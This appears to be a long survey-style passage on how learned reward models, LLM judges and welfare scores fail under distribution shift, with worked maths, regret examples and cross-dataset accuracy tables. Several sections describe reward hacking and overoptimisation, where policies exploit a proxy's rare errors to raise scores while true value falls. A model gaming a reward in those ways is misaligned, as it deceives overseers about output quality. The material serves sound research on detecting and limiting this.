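# Learned proxies for value and welfare: how they fail under distribution shift, and how swap tests and stress tests expose it

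## What a learned value or welfare score is, and what can shift

A learned proxy is a model that researchers fit to labels so that its output, usually a single number, can stand in for something nobody can observe directly, such as how much people value an answer, how well a person is doing, or what an AI system prefers. Developers use these scores to rank chatbot answers, filter training data, train new models and grade finished ones. Some researchers also use them to measure welfare, including the possible welfare of AI systems.

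A score of this kind can agree closely with human labels on its makers' own test data and still go badly wrong on different tasks, with different labellers, or once somebody starts choosing outputs because they score well. The cause is called distribution shift, a difference between the data people used to train a proxy and the data they later apply it to.

### From labels to a score

Suppose a company wants its chatbot to give helpful answers. Staff collect prompts (the questions and requests that users type) and have one or more language models write two answers to each. Annotators, following written instructions, mark the answer they prefer. Engineers then fit a model that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a number, adjusting it until the preferred answer tends to get the higher number. The company then uses this model in place of annotators, at far lower cost, to score answers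 that no annotator will see.

The labels are less reliable than they look. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that annotators judge under particular instructions, in a cultural context and under time pressure. Two reasonable people may disagree about the same pair, and some will reward a confident tone even when the answer is wrong. A model fitted to those labels will tend to reproduce such habits.

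The usual way to turn comparisons into numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a score r and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 7 and 6 give the same 73% as scores of 1 and 0.

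To learn scores from the annotators' choices, the engineers use the formula to compute the probability that the current scores assign to the choice made in each labelled pair. The penalty is minus the logarithm of that probability. If the preferred answer scores 1 point higher than the other, the penalty is 0.31. If it scores 2 points higher, the penalty falls to 0.13, and if it scores 1 point lower, the penalty is 1.31. Training changes the model's parameters to lower the average penalty over all pairs, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) identifies as logistic regression on score differences.

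Pairwise accuracy, the standard measure of success, is the share of labelled pairs in which the proxy scores the preferred item higher. Random guessing gets 50%. Only the order of the scores matters, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 5.

### The missing zero

Both answers in a training pair normally respond to the same prompt, so training doesn't determine how scores compare across prompts. Suppose a model gives two answers to a tax question scores of 3 and 2, and two poems written for another prompt scores of 1 and 0. Someone who keeps the two highest-scoring answers of the four keeps both tax answers. Adding 5 to both poems' scores leaves the gap between them at 1, the predicted probability that the first is preferred at 73%, and the training penalty and pairwise accuracy unchanged. But the poems now score 6 and 5, so the same person would keep the poems instead.

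Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, give the general proof. Write the score of response y to prompt x as r(x, y), and define a second score r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x), where c is any function of the prompt alone. For two responses to the same prompt, c(x) cancels in the subtraction. The Bradley–Terry penalty therefore cannot tell r from r′, and neither can pairwise accuracy or a procedure that picks the best response to a single prompt. *ResponseRank* (2025) draws the practical consequence: if a dataset compares poems with poems and code with code but never one with the other, a comparison of scores across the two has no grounding in the data. (Training on ratings is different, because a rating of 4 out of 4 pins down a level as well as an order.)

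So pairwise training doesn't justify comparing raw scores across prompts, but Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's own experiment suggests that the comparison can still be useful in practice. They took 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a public dataset with four responses per prompt, each rated by annotators from 0 to 4 for helpfulness. They used each of six open reward models to select the highest-scoring 30% of all the responses. The selected responses averaged between 3.20 and 3.33, against 2.83 for a random selection. Then they subtracted from each score the model's average score on separate reference answers to the same prompt, and selected again. This didn't change any ranking within a prompt, but it lowered the average helpfulness of the selected responses for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The drop was 0.15 to 0.33 for the three models trained on pairs, so even their supposedly arbitrary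 score levels for each prompt held useful information. A likely reason is that each model uses one network to score every prompt, so the signs of quality it learned on one prompt carry over to others.

That information doesn't transfer well to other datasets, though. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set a cut-off that kept 30% of the responses in one half of HelpSteer, the same cut-off kept 26 to 35% of the other half, but for five of the six models it kept 46 to 60% of a sister dataset, HelpSteer2. Pairwise accuracy also doesn't show which model better estimates each prompt's average rating. In an experiment with otherwise matched models, the one trained without information about those averages had slightly higher pairwise accuracy (76.1% against 75.3%) but selected responses rated 0.12 points lower.

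### Reward models, LLM judges and welfare scores

A reward model is a learned proxy that scores a response to a prompt, usually after training on human choices between two responses. It is a language model whose last layer outputs one number instead of the next word. Developers can draw several answers from a chatbot and keep the one with the highest score (best-of-n selection), or they can use reinforcement learning to adjust the chatbot until its answers score higher. In either case, the system producing the answers is called the policy. Reward scores have no common unit across models, so *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, converts scores to ranks within each prompt before averaging when it compares how different reward models rate the same systems.

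An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade or compare outputs in place of a human rater. Instead of fitting a model to ratings, the developer writes instructions and, often, a list of criteria, and relies on what the model learned in its earlier training. The judge may pick the better of two responses or give one response a numerical score, and *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) treats agreement between those two formats as a reliability problem. Human annotators in the same study were inconsistent too. *Dear Algo* (2026), which describes a search and recommendation system, defines the judge as the combination of the model and its version, the prompt, the rubric, the scale, the decoding method (how the model picks its output words) and the threshold. Strictly, changing any of these creates a different proxy that needs checking again. Averaging can also affect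 the scores. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski scored responses by the mean of ten sampled digits, one commercial judge gave tied scores to 27% of the pairs within a prompt and another to 36%.

A welfare score applies the same machinery to how good or bad something is for someone. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI with Shared Human Values*, fitted one to workers' rankings of everyday situations by pleasantness. Other researchers put the questions to the AI system itself. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, showed language models two possible outcomes at a time, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" They repeated each question with the options in the other order, then fitted a Thurstonian model, a relative of Bradley–Terry in which every outcome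 has an average utility μ and a spread σ:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With both spreads at 1, a gap of 1 in average utility gives 76%; with both at 2, the same gap gives only 64%. Mazeika and colleagues warn against confusing a utility of this sort with a reward model. A reward model summarises what human labellers chose, while their utilities summarise what the language model itself chose.

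Changing the question format, usually called the elicitation instrument, can change what a score measures. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* study (2026), Richard Ren and colleagues replaced hypothetical outcomes with transcripts of conversations, formatted as if the model had taken part in them. They asked, "Which one of these experiences made you more happy / less sad?" (quoted in Williams, *Do bots feel bad?*, 2026). The resulting scores run from +2.30 for positive personal reflection to −1.63 for a user's attempt to bypass the model's safety training. Comparisons alone can't determine which scores are positive or negative, as explained above, so the researchers needed a separate technique to find a zero point. Williams doubts that the answers reveal anything beyond preferences, such as states that function as pleasure or pain.

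### Four ways the data can shift

The simplest shift is to new prompts or tasks. For example, a reward model trained on labels for cookery questions may learn to score answers with numbered steps more highly, and continue to do so when the user wants a letter of condolence.

A learned score can misjudge responses from a new source even when the prompts stay the same. A teacher who has marked only her own pupils may come to treat tidy paragraphs as a sign of careful thought, because in her class the two go together. She would then overrate careless essays on the same topic from a school that drills everyone in tidy paragraphs. For reward models, the source is usually another language model. *RewardBench 2* found that reward models slightly favour responses written by the model they were built from, and it drew responses from many models to limit the effect.

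New annotators or new instructions can change the correct score for an item even though the item stays the same. Tourists may rate a restaurant differently from locals, and people told to judge the food may rate it differently from people told to judge the whole evening. A proxy that predicted the locals' ratings perfectly would then be wrong about the tourists' ratings, and more data from locals would not help.

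Optimising for a score causes its own distribution shift. Suppose recruitment software learns from past hires that good applicants tend to mention project management. Once applicants find out, they all mention it, and the phrase no longer helps identify the good ones. Using the score has changed the data, even though the task and the raters are the same. The same thing happens when developers select or train a policy against a reward model, because a search for high scores finds both good outputs and outputs that the model scores too highly by mistake. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example. In its simulated world of two rooms, the true reward was for staying in the inner room, and the training comparisons contained little about the outer one. The fitted networks gave some places in the outer room spuriously high scores,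 and where those scores exceeded every score in the inner room, a policy trained to maximise the score could do better by leaving. If the search continues long enough, it can reach overoptimisation, where the proxy score keeps rising while what it stands for stalls or falls.

These shifts rarely happen one at a time. HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 have the same purpose, but differences between prompts account for about a quarter of the variation in human ratings in HelpSteer and almost none in HelpSteer2. The datasets differ in where the responses came from, who rated them and how, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski say they cannot separate these causes. So when a proxy does worse on a second dataset, the drop alone does not show which change caused it.

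### Why the usual test misses all of them

Before fitting a model, engineers normally set aside a random portion of the labelled pairs and later measure pairwise accuracy on it. This held-out split is good at catching a model that has memorised its training pairs. But it has the same kinds of prompt, response writers, annotators and instructions as the training pairs, and it dates from before anyone optimised against the score. If a reward model gets 75% of 1,000 held-out pairs right, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points. Its makers can then be fairly confident of 72 to 78% accuracy on further pairs from the same collection, but this range accounts only for sampling error.

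In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained each reward model on one dataset of helpfulness or harmlessness comparisons. They then measured its accuracy on that dataset's held-out split and on other datasets with the same broad aim, none of which it had trained on. Success on the held-out split often did not carry over to the other datasets. The reward models learned from labels that a weaker model had produced, so the problem may be larger or smaller for models trained directly on human labels.

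Another approach is a proxy swap, which replaces one proxy with another as the scorer, holds everything else fixed, and records which conclusions change. When the proxies are LLM judges, this is a judge swap. "Proxy swap" is an umbrella term for tests that researchers have published under several names. *MindTailor* (2026), a paper on a system for personalised emotional support, uses the name "inter-judge agreement". Pairs of its three judge models gave the same verdict (win, loss or tie) on 66 to 76% of comparisons, and on 82 to 91% excluding ties. These rates are similar to the human agreement rates that the paper uses as a reference point, 63% with ties and 81% without. Even with agreement this high, swapping judges can change which system wins. If a system wins 52% of decided comparisons under one judge, a second judge that agrees on 91% of them could put the figure anywhere from 43 to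 61%.

McKinney and colleagues use "relearning" for a closely related test, a policy swap, in which they freeze the learned reward, train a new policy on it from scratch, and check how that policy performs under the true reward. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, doesn't name its version, but advises researchers to check whether a policy improves under independent tests as well as under the reward model that trained it.

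## How a small average error becomes a large loss

Engineers usually report a proxy's error as an average over its test data. Its users care more about how much true value they lose by choosing outputs with it, and the technical name for that loss is regret. Write J(π) for the average true value of the outputs of a policy π. Then

regret(π̂) = J(π*) − J(π̂),

where π* is the best available policy and π̂ is the policy that people chose for its proxy score. If the best policy averages 0.9 and the chosen one averages 0.6, the regret is 0.3.

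In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) proved that if the proxy's expected error is low enough, regret is low even in the worst case. But they also proved that for any fixed level of error, there are realistic data distributions on which a proxy with that error can still produce a policy with large regret. They attribute this mainly to the distribution shift that optimisation causes, and show that similar problems remain under regularised training, which penalises a policy for moving away from its starting model.

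### One bad answer in a thousand

Suppose a chatbot's answers have true values between 0 and 1, and a proxy scores 99.9% of them exactly right. The other 0.1% are worthless (true value 0), but the proxy scores them 2. The mean error is 0.001 × 2 = 0.002. Pairwise accuracy is 99.8%, because the proxy misranks a pair only when one answer is worthless and the other is ordinary. In a test on 1,000 random pairs, the proxy would make about two mistakes, far fewer than the number of pairs on which human annotators would disagree.

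Choosing the answer with the highest possible score will still select a bad one every time, because a bad answer's score of 2 is higher than any ordinary score. Best-of-n selection is less extreme because it can pick a bad answer only if at least one is among the n drawn, which has probability 1 − 0.999^n.

Suppose also that the true values of ordinary answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of n ordinary answers then has an average value of n/(n + 1), so the average true value of the selected answer is 0.999^n × n/(n + 1).

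| Answers drawn (n) | Chance that a bad one is present | Average proxy score of the pick | Average true value of the pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 31 | 3.1% | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.09 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.63 | 0.37 |

The true value peaks at n = 31 and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. Researchers have measured curves of this shape with real reward models.

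The same numbers help explain how both of Fluri and colleagues' results can be true. Suppose the proxy gives all the bad answers the same score and scores the ordinary ones correctly. To rank a worthless answer above a perfect one, it must overrate the bad answers by more than 1, which adds more than 0.001 to the mean error. A mean error below 0.001 would therefore rule out this mistake. But that threshold depends on how common the bad answers are. If they made up only 0.01% of the data, a proxy could score them at 2 with a mean error of 0.0002. A developer therefore can't tell what test error would be safe without knowing how rare the worst answers are.

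### Error multiplied by coverage

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, express the problem as a product. For any policy, the gap between its average proxy score and its average true value is at most

C × √(mean squared error on the proxy's training data).

The coverage coefficient C measures how far the policy's outputs have moved from the training data. It is computed by dividing the probability of each output under the policy by its probability in the training data, squaring the ratio, averaging over the training data and taking the square root. C is 1 when the policy's distribution matches that of the training data.

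In the example, a policy that gives only bad answers makes them 1,000 times as common as they were in the data, so C = √(0.001 × 1,000²) = 31.6. The root mean squared error is √(0.001 × 2²) = 0.063. The bound is the product of the two, 2, which equals the gap between the proxy score of 2 and the true value of 0. (Tang and colleagues keep rewards between 0 and 1, but the inequality holds on any scale.) The bound is usually looser than this, and developers can't normally calculate the root mean squared error from pairwise labels.

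Tang and colleagues also show that C is at most the product of one coefficient for the change in prompts and another for the change in responses. So if the coefficient is 3 for new prompts and 10 for a drifting policy, the original error could grow by a factor of up to 30.

A bound of this kind suggests which outputs people should label. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, studied developers who can afford a limited number of expert labels to correct an LLM judge before training against it. In one case they analyse, very like the example above, the model rarely produces any of a set of bad outputs, the judge overrates all of them, and each label corrects the judge only on the output it belongs to. If there are 1,000 bad outputs that together make up 0.1% of what the model produces, their theorem implies that even 1.8 million labels on typical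 outputs of the current model, the obvious choice, will very probably leave enough errors for strong optimisation to find. About 20,000 labels would be enough if the developers chose the outputs better.

Dandapanthula and colleagues' method, envelope sampling, starts from the model that training against the uncorrected judge would produce, then gives extra weight to outputs that even this model rarely writes. The contrast between 1.8 million and 20,000 probably overstates the practical benefit, because in practice a label on one output also improves the scores of similar ones. But in experiments on clinical notes and on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), correcting the judge with envelope samples reduced reward hacking (exploiting errors in a score), while correcting it with ordinary samples did not. The theory assumes that the true reward is close to the judge's, which Dandapanthula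 and colleagues admit nobody can typically verify.

### Which way the true value moves

These bounds limit how bad things can get, but they don't say whether a little more optimisation will help or hurt. For that, it is useful to model optimisation as an exponential tilt. Let p(y) be the probability of answer y before optimisation, r(y) its proxy score and v(y) its true value. After a tilt of strength t, the probabilities are

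p_t(y) = p(y) e^(t·r(y)) / Z(t),

where Z(t) makes them add up to 1. The tilt is also the exact solution to a standard training problem, which is to maximise the average proxy score minus a penalty for moving away from p. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another that equals 0 when they are identical.

As t increases, the probability of an answer grows if its score is above the current average and shrinks if it is below:

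dp_t(y)/dt = p_t(y) × (r(y) − E_t[r]),

where E_t means the average under p_t. Multiplying by v(y) and adding up over all answers gives the change in average true value:

dE_t[v]/dt = E_t[v·r] − E_t[v]·E_t[r] = Cov_t(v, r).

So the true value changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the proxy under the current distribution. Replacing v with r in the same formula shows that the proxy score changes at a rate equal to its own variance, which is never negative, so the score never falls. As Gaikwad (2025) points out in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, when the variance is positive and the covariance is zero or negative, the proxy score rises while the true value stalls or declines.

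In the 0.1% example, the covariance starts at +0.08. Higher-scoring answers are mostly better, so tilting at first raises the average true value, from 0.50 to 0.68. The covariance passes through zero at a strength of about 3. By then the distribution contains mostly good ordinary answers plus a growing share of bad ones with even higher scores, so from then on a higher score is a sign of lower quality. At a strength of 5, the covariance is −0.22 and the average true value has fallen to 0.46. At 10, the average true value is almost 0. This reversal happens without any change in the proxy, and a correlation measured on the original data can't reveal it, because that correlation weights answers by how common they were at the start.

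Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, add a second-order term to the covariance rule. If d is the KL divergence from the starting distribution, the gain in human-rated quality is approximately

gain(d) ≈ A√d + Bd.

To calculate the coefficients, write J̄ for an item's human rating minus the average rating, and Z for its proxy score in standard deviations from the mean. Then

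A = √2 · E[J̄Z] and B = E[J̄Z²] − (2/3) · E[J̄Z] · E[Z³].

A measures how well the proxy and the ratings agree, and B corrects for curvature. If A is positive and B is negative, the gain has begun to level off.

Choi and colleagues ran four tests on three collections of human ratings, which covered summaries, translations and stories. One test reused the summary ratings with a GPT-4o judge as the proxy. In each test, they estimated both coefficients on 30% of the items and used them to predict the gain on the other 70%. At d = 0.10, the average prediction error was between 4 and 17% of the average gain with both coefficients, and between 5 and 24% with A alone. A forecast based only on how consistent the human raters were did much worse, and for the GPT-4o judge its error was more than twice the gain. Some flexible curve-fitting methods did about as well as the two-term formula, so the formula's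 main advantage is that it is simple to interpret.

These tests reweighted existing texts instead of training a model. When Choi and colleagues trained a small language model, it achieved only about half the gain that an ideal tilt would have produced at the same KL divergence. They measured the gain with a second reward model instead of human raters.

The formula is also reliable only for gentle optimisation. In the 0.1% example, it correctly predicts a gain of 0.12 at d = 0.10. At d = 2.6 it predicts a gain of 0.55, which would take the average true value above its maximum of 1, while the actual result is a loss of 0.04. Choi and colleagues warn against using the formula outside the range they checked, but even picking the better of two answers normally means a KL divergence of 0.19, which is above their limit of 0.10. Rare errors may also be missing from the calibration data. In the example,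 a random sample of 300 rated answers has a 74% chance of containing no bad ones.

### Proxies that leave something out

Besides making accidental errors, a proxy can ignore something that matters, and optimisation may then make that thing worse. *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models the world as a list of attributes, all of which people want more of. Limited resources force trade-offs between the attributes, and the proxy depends on only some of them. If optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. If any were higher, the optimiser could reduce it, use the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy includes, and raise the score.

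That outcome needn't be a disaster, because the neglected attributes may matter little. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition for harm is a mathematical property called compactness. Roughly, it requires that changing the world in any direction, if continued far enough, will either exhaust the available resources or push true utility below any chosen level. If this condition holds and a neglected attribute can fall far enough, optimising an incomplete proxy will push true utility down to any level.

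Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the compactness condition is both too weak and too strong. His example has two goods, happiness x and beauty y, with true utility x + y and the resource limit 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The proxy counts only happiness, so maximising it reduces beauty to 0 and raises both happiness and true utility to about 4.25. Someone who started with 3 of each good falls from a utility of 6, but someone who started with 2 of each rises slightly from 4. The condition is too weak because it holds in both cases, even though only the first person is worse off. It is too strong because it excludes every utility function that has a minimum, and a proxy can do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

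Neth proposes two conditions instead. The first, Minimal Balance, holds if every best achievable state has more than the minimum of at least one neglected feature. Maximising the proxy then can't reach the best outcome, which in his example has a utility of about 6.64. The stronger condition, Actual Balance, holds if the world already has more than the minimum of some neglected feature and every achievable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy will then eventually leave people worse off than doing nothing would. Actual Balance holds for the person who starts with 3 of each good, but not for the one who starts with 2.

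The best outcome exceeds the proxy's outcome by about 2.4 here, which is also the most utility it would be worth giving up to measure and maximise true utility directly. Neth argues that Actual Balance is plausible wherever the neglected features contribute a lot to value. His conclusions concern the long run, however, and the model gives no estimate of how soon the harm begins.

### Can limited optimisation contain the risk?

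Optimising less hard can limit this loss. In the 0.1% example, best-of-10 selection raises the true value from 0.50 to 0.90, with only a 1% chance that the ten answers include a bad one. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) shows that if the proxy's errors lie within a range of width M, moving a KL divergence of d from the starting policy can widen the gap between proxy score and true value by at most M√(d/2). This bound is very cautious. With M = 2, it guarantees an extra gap below 0.1 only when d is below 0.005, a small fraction of the divergence that best-of-2 selection produces.

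A better option may be to limit how much more likely any answer can become. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proposes a modified best-of-n method whose ideal version draws at random from the answers that score above a threshold. If the threshold admits the top 10% of answers in the example, no answer becomes more than ten times as likely as before. Bad answers make up 1% of the selection, and the average true value is 0.94, as good as the best result in the table. The method's performance also doesn't decline as n grows.

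Such limits work because the bad answers were rare to begin with, so they offer little protection against an error on common answers. In a five-answer example from Wahi, half of the starting model's answers are worthless but have a proxy score of 0.90. Picking the higher-scoring of two answers raises the average proxy score from 0.75 to 0.85 but cuts the average true value from 0.31 to 0.18. However, an ordinary held-out test would easily detect such a common error, so testing and limited optimisation complement each other.

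The combination can still fail if a few rare errors are enormous. Suppose the starting model gives a certain worthless answer once in a million times, and the proxy scores it at 10,000. A policy that gives this answer once in a thousand times raises its average proxy score by about 10, with a KL divergence of only about 0.006 from the starting model. Its other answers can stay the same, so users gain nothing. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that such policies exist whenever the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are not rare enough to offset their size. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of true value, optimisation with a KL penalty can achieve arbitrarily high true value.

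Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text sequences with extreme scores, but the ones they found were so improbable that a policy would have to change a lot to gain less than 0.03 in average reward. This is somewhat reassuring for models of that kind, although the researchers doubt that real errors are independent of true value. Capping the score removes the heavy-tail problem but doesn't help with the 0.1% example, where the highest score is only 2.

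Developers can also optimise pessimistically, by giving each answer the lowest score that is plausible given the data, though this is harder to implement than trusting the scores as they are. According to *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026), the guarantee for the pessimistic approach depends on how well the data cover the best policy, while the guarantee for trusting the scores depends on coverage of every policy the proxy might favour.

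Most of these methods leave developers to decide when to stop. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term "hacking threshold" for the point at which more optimisation starts to reduce true reward. It also lists other possible patterns, including a decline from the start. Neth considers a policy of optimising until things get worse, then stopping and building a better proxy. This requires much less than measuring true value exactly, but someone still has to notice the decline. The damage may be delayed or affect things that nobody measures, and a visible decline may have another cause.

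## Moving a score to new tasks, datasets and response sources

A proxy can lose accuracy on new data even before anyone optimises against it. To measure this drop, researchers train the same kind of proxy on each of several datasets and test each model on all of them. The results form a train-by-test matrix, with one row for each training set and one column for each test set. The usual held-out scores are on the diagonal.

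Le and colleagues built such matrices from six public datasets. Three contain pairs of responses compared for helpfulness (Anthropic Helpful, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback), and three contain pairs compared for harmlessness (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). The table shows pairwise accuracy, in per cent, for the helpfulness datasets. Each row gives the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on one dataset's own labels.

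| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.34 | 60.98 | 73.50 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.76 | 72.64 | 71.47 |
| UltraFeedback | 71.26 | 64.67 | 77.31 |

Comparing scores along a row can mislead, because some tests are harder than others. The HelpSteer3 model's score drops 18.4 points from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful. But even the model trained on Anthropic Helpful gets only 72.64% there, 6.7 points below the HelpSteer3 model's score on HelpSteer3. The other 11.7 points come from training on a different dataset, and comparing the two models' scores down the Anthropic Helpful column gives that figure directly. Anthropic's data seem to be hard for any model. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten language models on Anthropic's combined helpfulness and harmlessness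 data. None reached 0.74 on ROC-AUC, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

In Le and colleagues' results, models were on average 5.2 percentage points less accurate when trained on a different dataset from the one they were tested on, across both categories and two model families. The average gap was 8.4 points for helpfulness and 2.0 for harmlessness. The harmlessness gap is small because of the Llama results on PKU-SafeRLHF, where the model trained on that dataset scored 89.28%, below those trained on Anthropic Harmless (92.64%) and RAIL (96.48%). Training on the same dataset usually gives higher accuracy, though, and *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) reports the same result in most cases in a separate comparison of three datasets.

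### A large model with a small teacher

Le and colleagues were mainly interested in weak-to-strong training, which imitates a future in which people must supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A small "teacher" model learns from the original labels on half of a training set, then labels the other half. A larger "student" model learns only from the teacher's labels. The researchers used Llama-3.2-1B to teach Llama-3.1-8B, and Qwen3-1.7B to teach Qwen3-8B.

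Write A(S, T) for a model's accuracy on dataset T after training on dataset S. Le and colleagues use three measures:

raw gain(S) = A_student(S, S) − A_teacher(S, S)

out-of-distribution gain(S, T) = A_student(S, T) − A_teacher(S, T)

net transfer(S, T) = out-of-distribution gain(S, T) − max(0, −raw gain(S)).

Net transfer subtracts any accuracy a student loses on its home dataset, so a student can't get a good score by sacrificing that accuracy. One training method gained 9.95 points on Anthropic Helpful but lost 15.67 on HelpSteer3, its home dataset, for a net transfer of −5.72.

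The next table shows the Qwen models trained on HelpSteer3. Anchoring is the researchers' proposed remedy.

| Model | HelpSteer3 | UltraFeedback | Anthropic Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small teacher | 75.74 | 67.42 | 59.43 |
| Student, plain training | 72.68 | 67.59 | 59.39 |
| Student, with anchoring | 76.07 | 72.11 | 56.82 |
| Large model, original labels | 79.23 | 71.88 | 58.40 |

With plain training, the student scored 3.06 points below its teacher on the in-distribution test set, HelpSteer3, and about the same as its teacher on the other datasets. With anchoring, it scored 0.33 points above its teacher on HelpSteer3 (76.07 against 75.74), a difference of about three of the test set's 915 pairs. It scored 4.69 points above its teacher on UltraFeedback and 2.61 points below on Anthropic Helpful. Net transfer equals these out-of-distribution differences because there was no in-distribution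 loss to subtract. A developer who looked only at HelpSteer3 would conclude that the student was as good as its teacher, and would miss both the improvement on UltraFeedback and the decline on Anthropic Helpful.

The teacher's mistakes can't fully explain the decline. The large model trained on HelpSteer3's original labels also scored below the small teacher on Anthropic Helpful, although the difference is small enough to be chance.

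### Representation anchoring

As a language model reads a text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every token (a word or part of a word). These lists are called hidden states, and a reward model computes its score from those in the last layer. Le and colleagues suspected that training on one dataset replaces generally useful features in the hidden states with features that work only on that dataset. Their method, representation anchoring, keeps a frozen copy of the original model and adds a penalty to the training loss:

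λ × (average squared difference between the two models' hidden states).

The penalty applies only to the tokens of the two responses, normally in the last layer, with λ = 0.0001. It made training about 14% longer in a representative run, and it adds no overhead when the finished model scores responses.

The researchers compared each student with a large model trained on the target dataset's own labels. On unfamiliar datasets, plain students fell short by 6.37 points on average and anchored students by 5.45. Both figures include the 5.22 points that a large model loses by learning from another dataset's original labels. Plain students therefore lost a further 1.15 points because the teacher's labels were imperfect, while anchored students lost only 0.23. Anchoring removed most of this additional loss, but better labels for the same pairs would not have prevented the larger 5.22-point loss.

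The improvement also carried over to choosing between responses. Llama students trained on HelpSteer3 picked the best of four UltraFeedback responses 48.9% of the time with anchoring, up from 45.2% without it. An anchored student trained on UltraFeedback did so 55.5% of the time.

Anchoring sometimes made transfer worse. For the Llama student trained on Anthropic Helpful, it cut the gain on HelpSteer3 from 4.59 to 2.08 points. The Qwen student still declined on Anthropic Helpful at every anchoring strength and layer the researchers tried. They don't claim that changes in the hidden states are the only cause of poor transfer.

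### What a reward model memorises

A more specific explanation is that reward models pick up habits of the dataset along with signs of quality. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for these habits with a measure called counterfactual memorisation. For one labelled pair, it is

CM = E[P(correct) | pair in the training data] − E[P(correct) | pair held out],

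where P(correct) is the probability that the reward model gives to the annotator's choice, and E is an average over many trained models. Suppose a pair gets 0.95 when the models have trained on it and 0.55 when they haven't. Its CM is 0.40, so the models get it right largely because they have seen it. A pair with 0.95 and 0.93 has a CM of only 0.02, because what the models learned from other pairs was enough.

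The researchers used two datasets. PRISM has about 58,000 pairs, with responses from 21 chatbots. The part of Community Alignment that they used has about 137,000 pairs, with responses from one chatbot. For each dataset, they trained a reward model on each of 25 random subsets. Each pair was in 20 of the subsets, and they kept each user's pairs together. They then recorded features of each response, such as length, politeness and whether it refused the request, and trained a small network to predict memorisation from these features.

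In PRISM, the best predictor was which chatbots had written the responses. The reward models ranked the chatbots in much the same order as the human raters did. When a user had preferred the answer from a usually less popular chatbot, the models did moderately worse on pairs they had trained on and much worse on pairs they hadn't. In effect, they had learned the styles of 21 chatbots and memorised the exceptions. Those styles are useful evidence within PRISM, but they may be little help in judging a chatbot released later.

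The reward models also memorised easy pairs, when ideally they would learn general rules for those and memorise only the difficult ones. Training greatly improved their results on training pairs where users clearly favoured one answer, but did much less for equally easy held-out pairs. The training method for PRISM used how strongly each user preferred an answer, which may have contributed. But Verhoeven and colleagues found the same pattern in Community Alignment, where the method didn't use preference strength.

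On unseen pairs, the models relied too heavily on the simple rules that longer, more complex answers are better and that complying is better than refusing. They had to memorise cases that broke these rules, such as a preferred answer of a single word. Models learn the rules because they help on familiar data. When Oprea and Bâra gave their models explicit measures of length, refusal, toxicity and similarity to the prompt, the best score on Anthropic's data rose to 0.84. But rules like these may not hold on other data. The preferred response is the longer one in 56 to 59% of pairs in Le and colleagues' helpfulness datasets, but in only 34 to 43% of pairs in their harmlessness datasets.

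Verhoeven and colleagues' results could plausibly explain poor transfer, but they didn't test their models on a new dataset. They describe the links they found as associations rather than causes. Their main reward model had only 1 billion parameters, although a more limited check with a 3-billion-parameter model gave similar results. They also trained for three passes through the data to bring out memorisation, even though accuracy was best after one, so ordinary reward models may memorise less.

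### New prompts and new responses

*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) was an early experiment that separated the effect of new prompts from that of new responses. The researchers tested a small reward model trained to compare English summaries. They machine-translated the source texts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German, and averaged the results over the three languages.

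| Translated | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Prompts | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| Responses | 65.7% | 20.0% |
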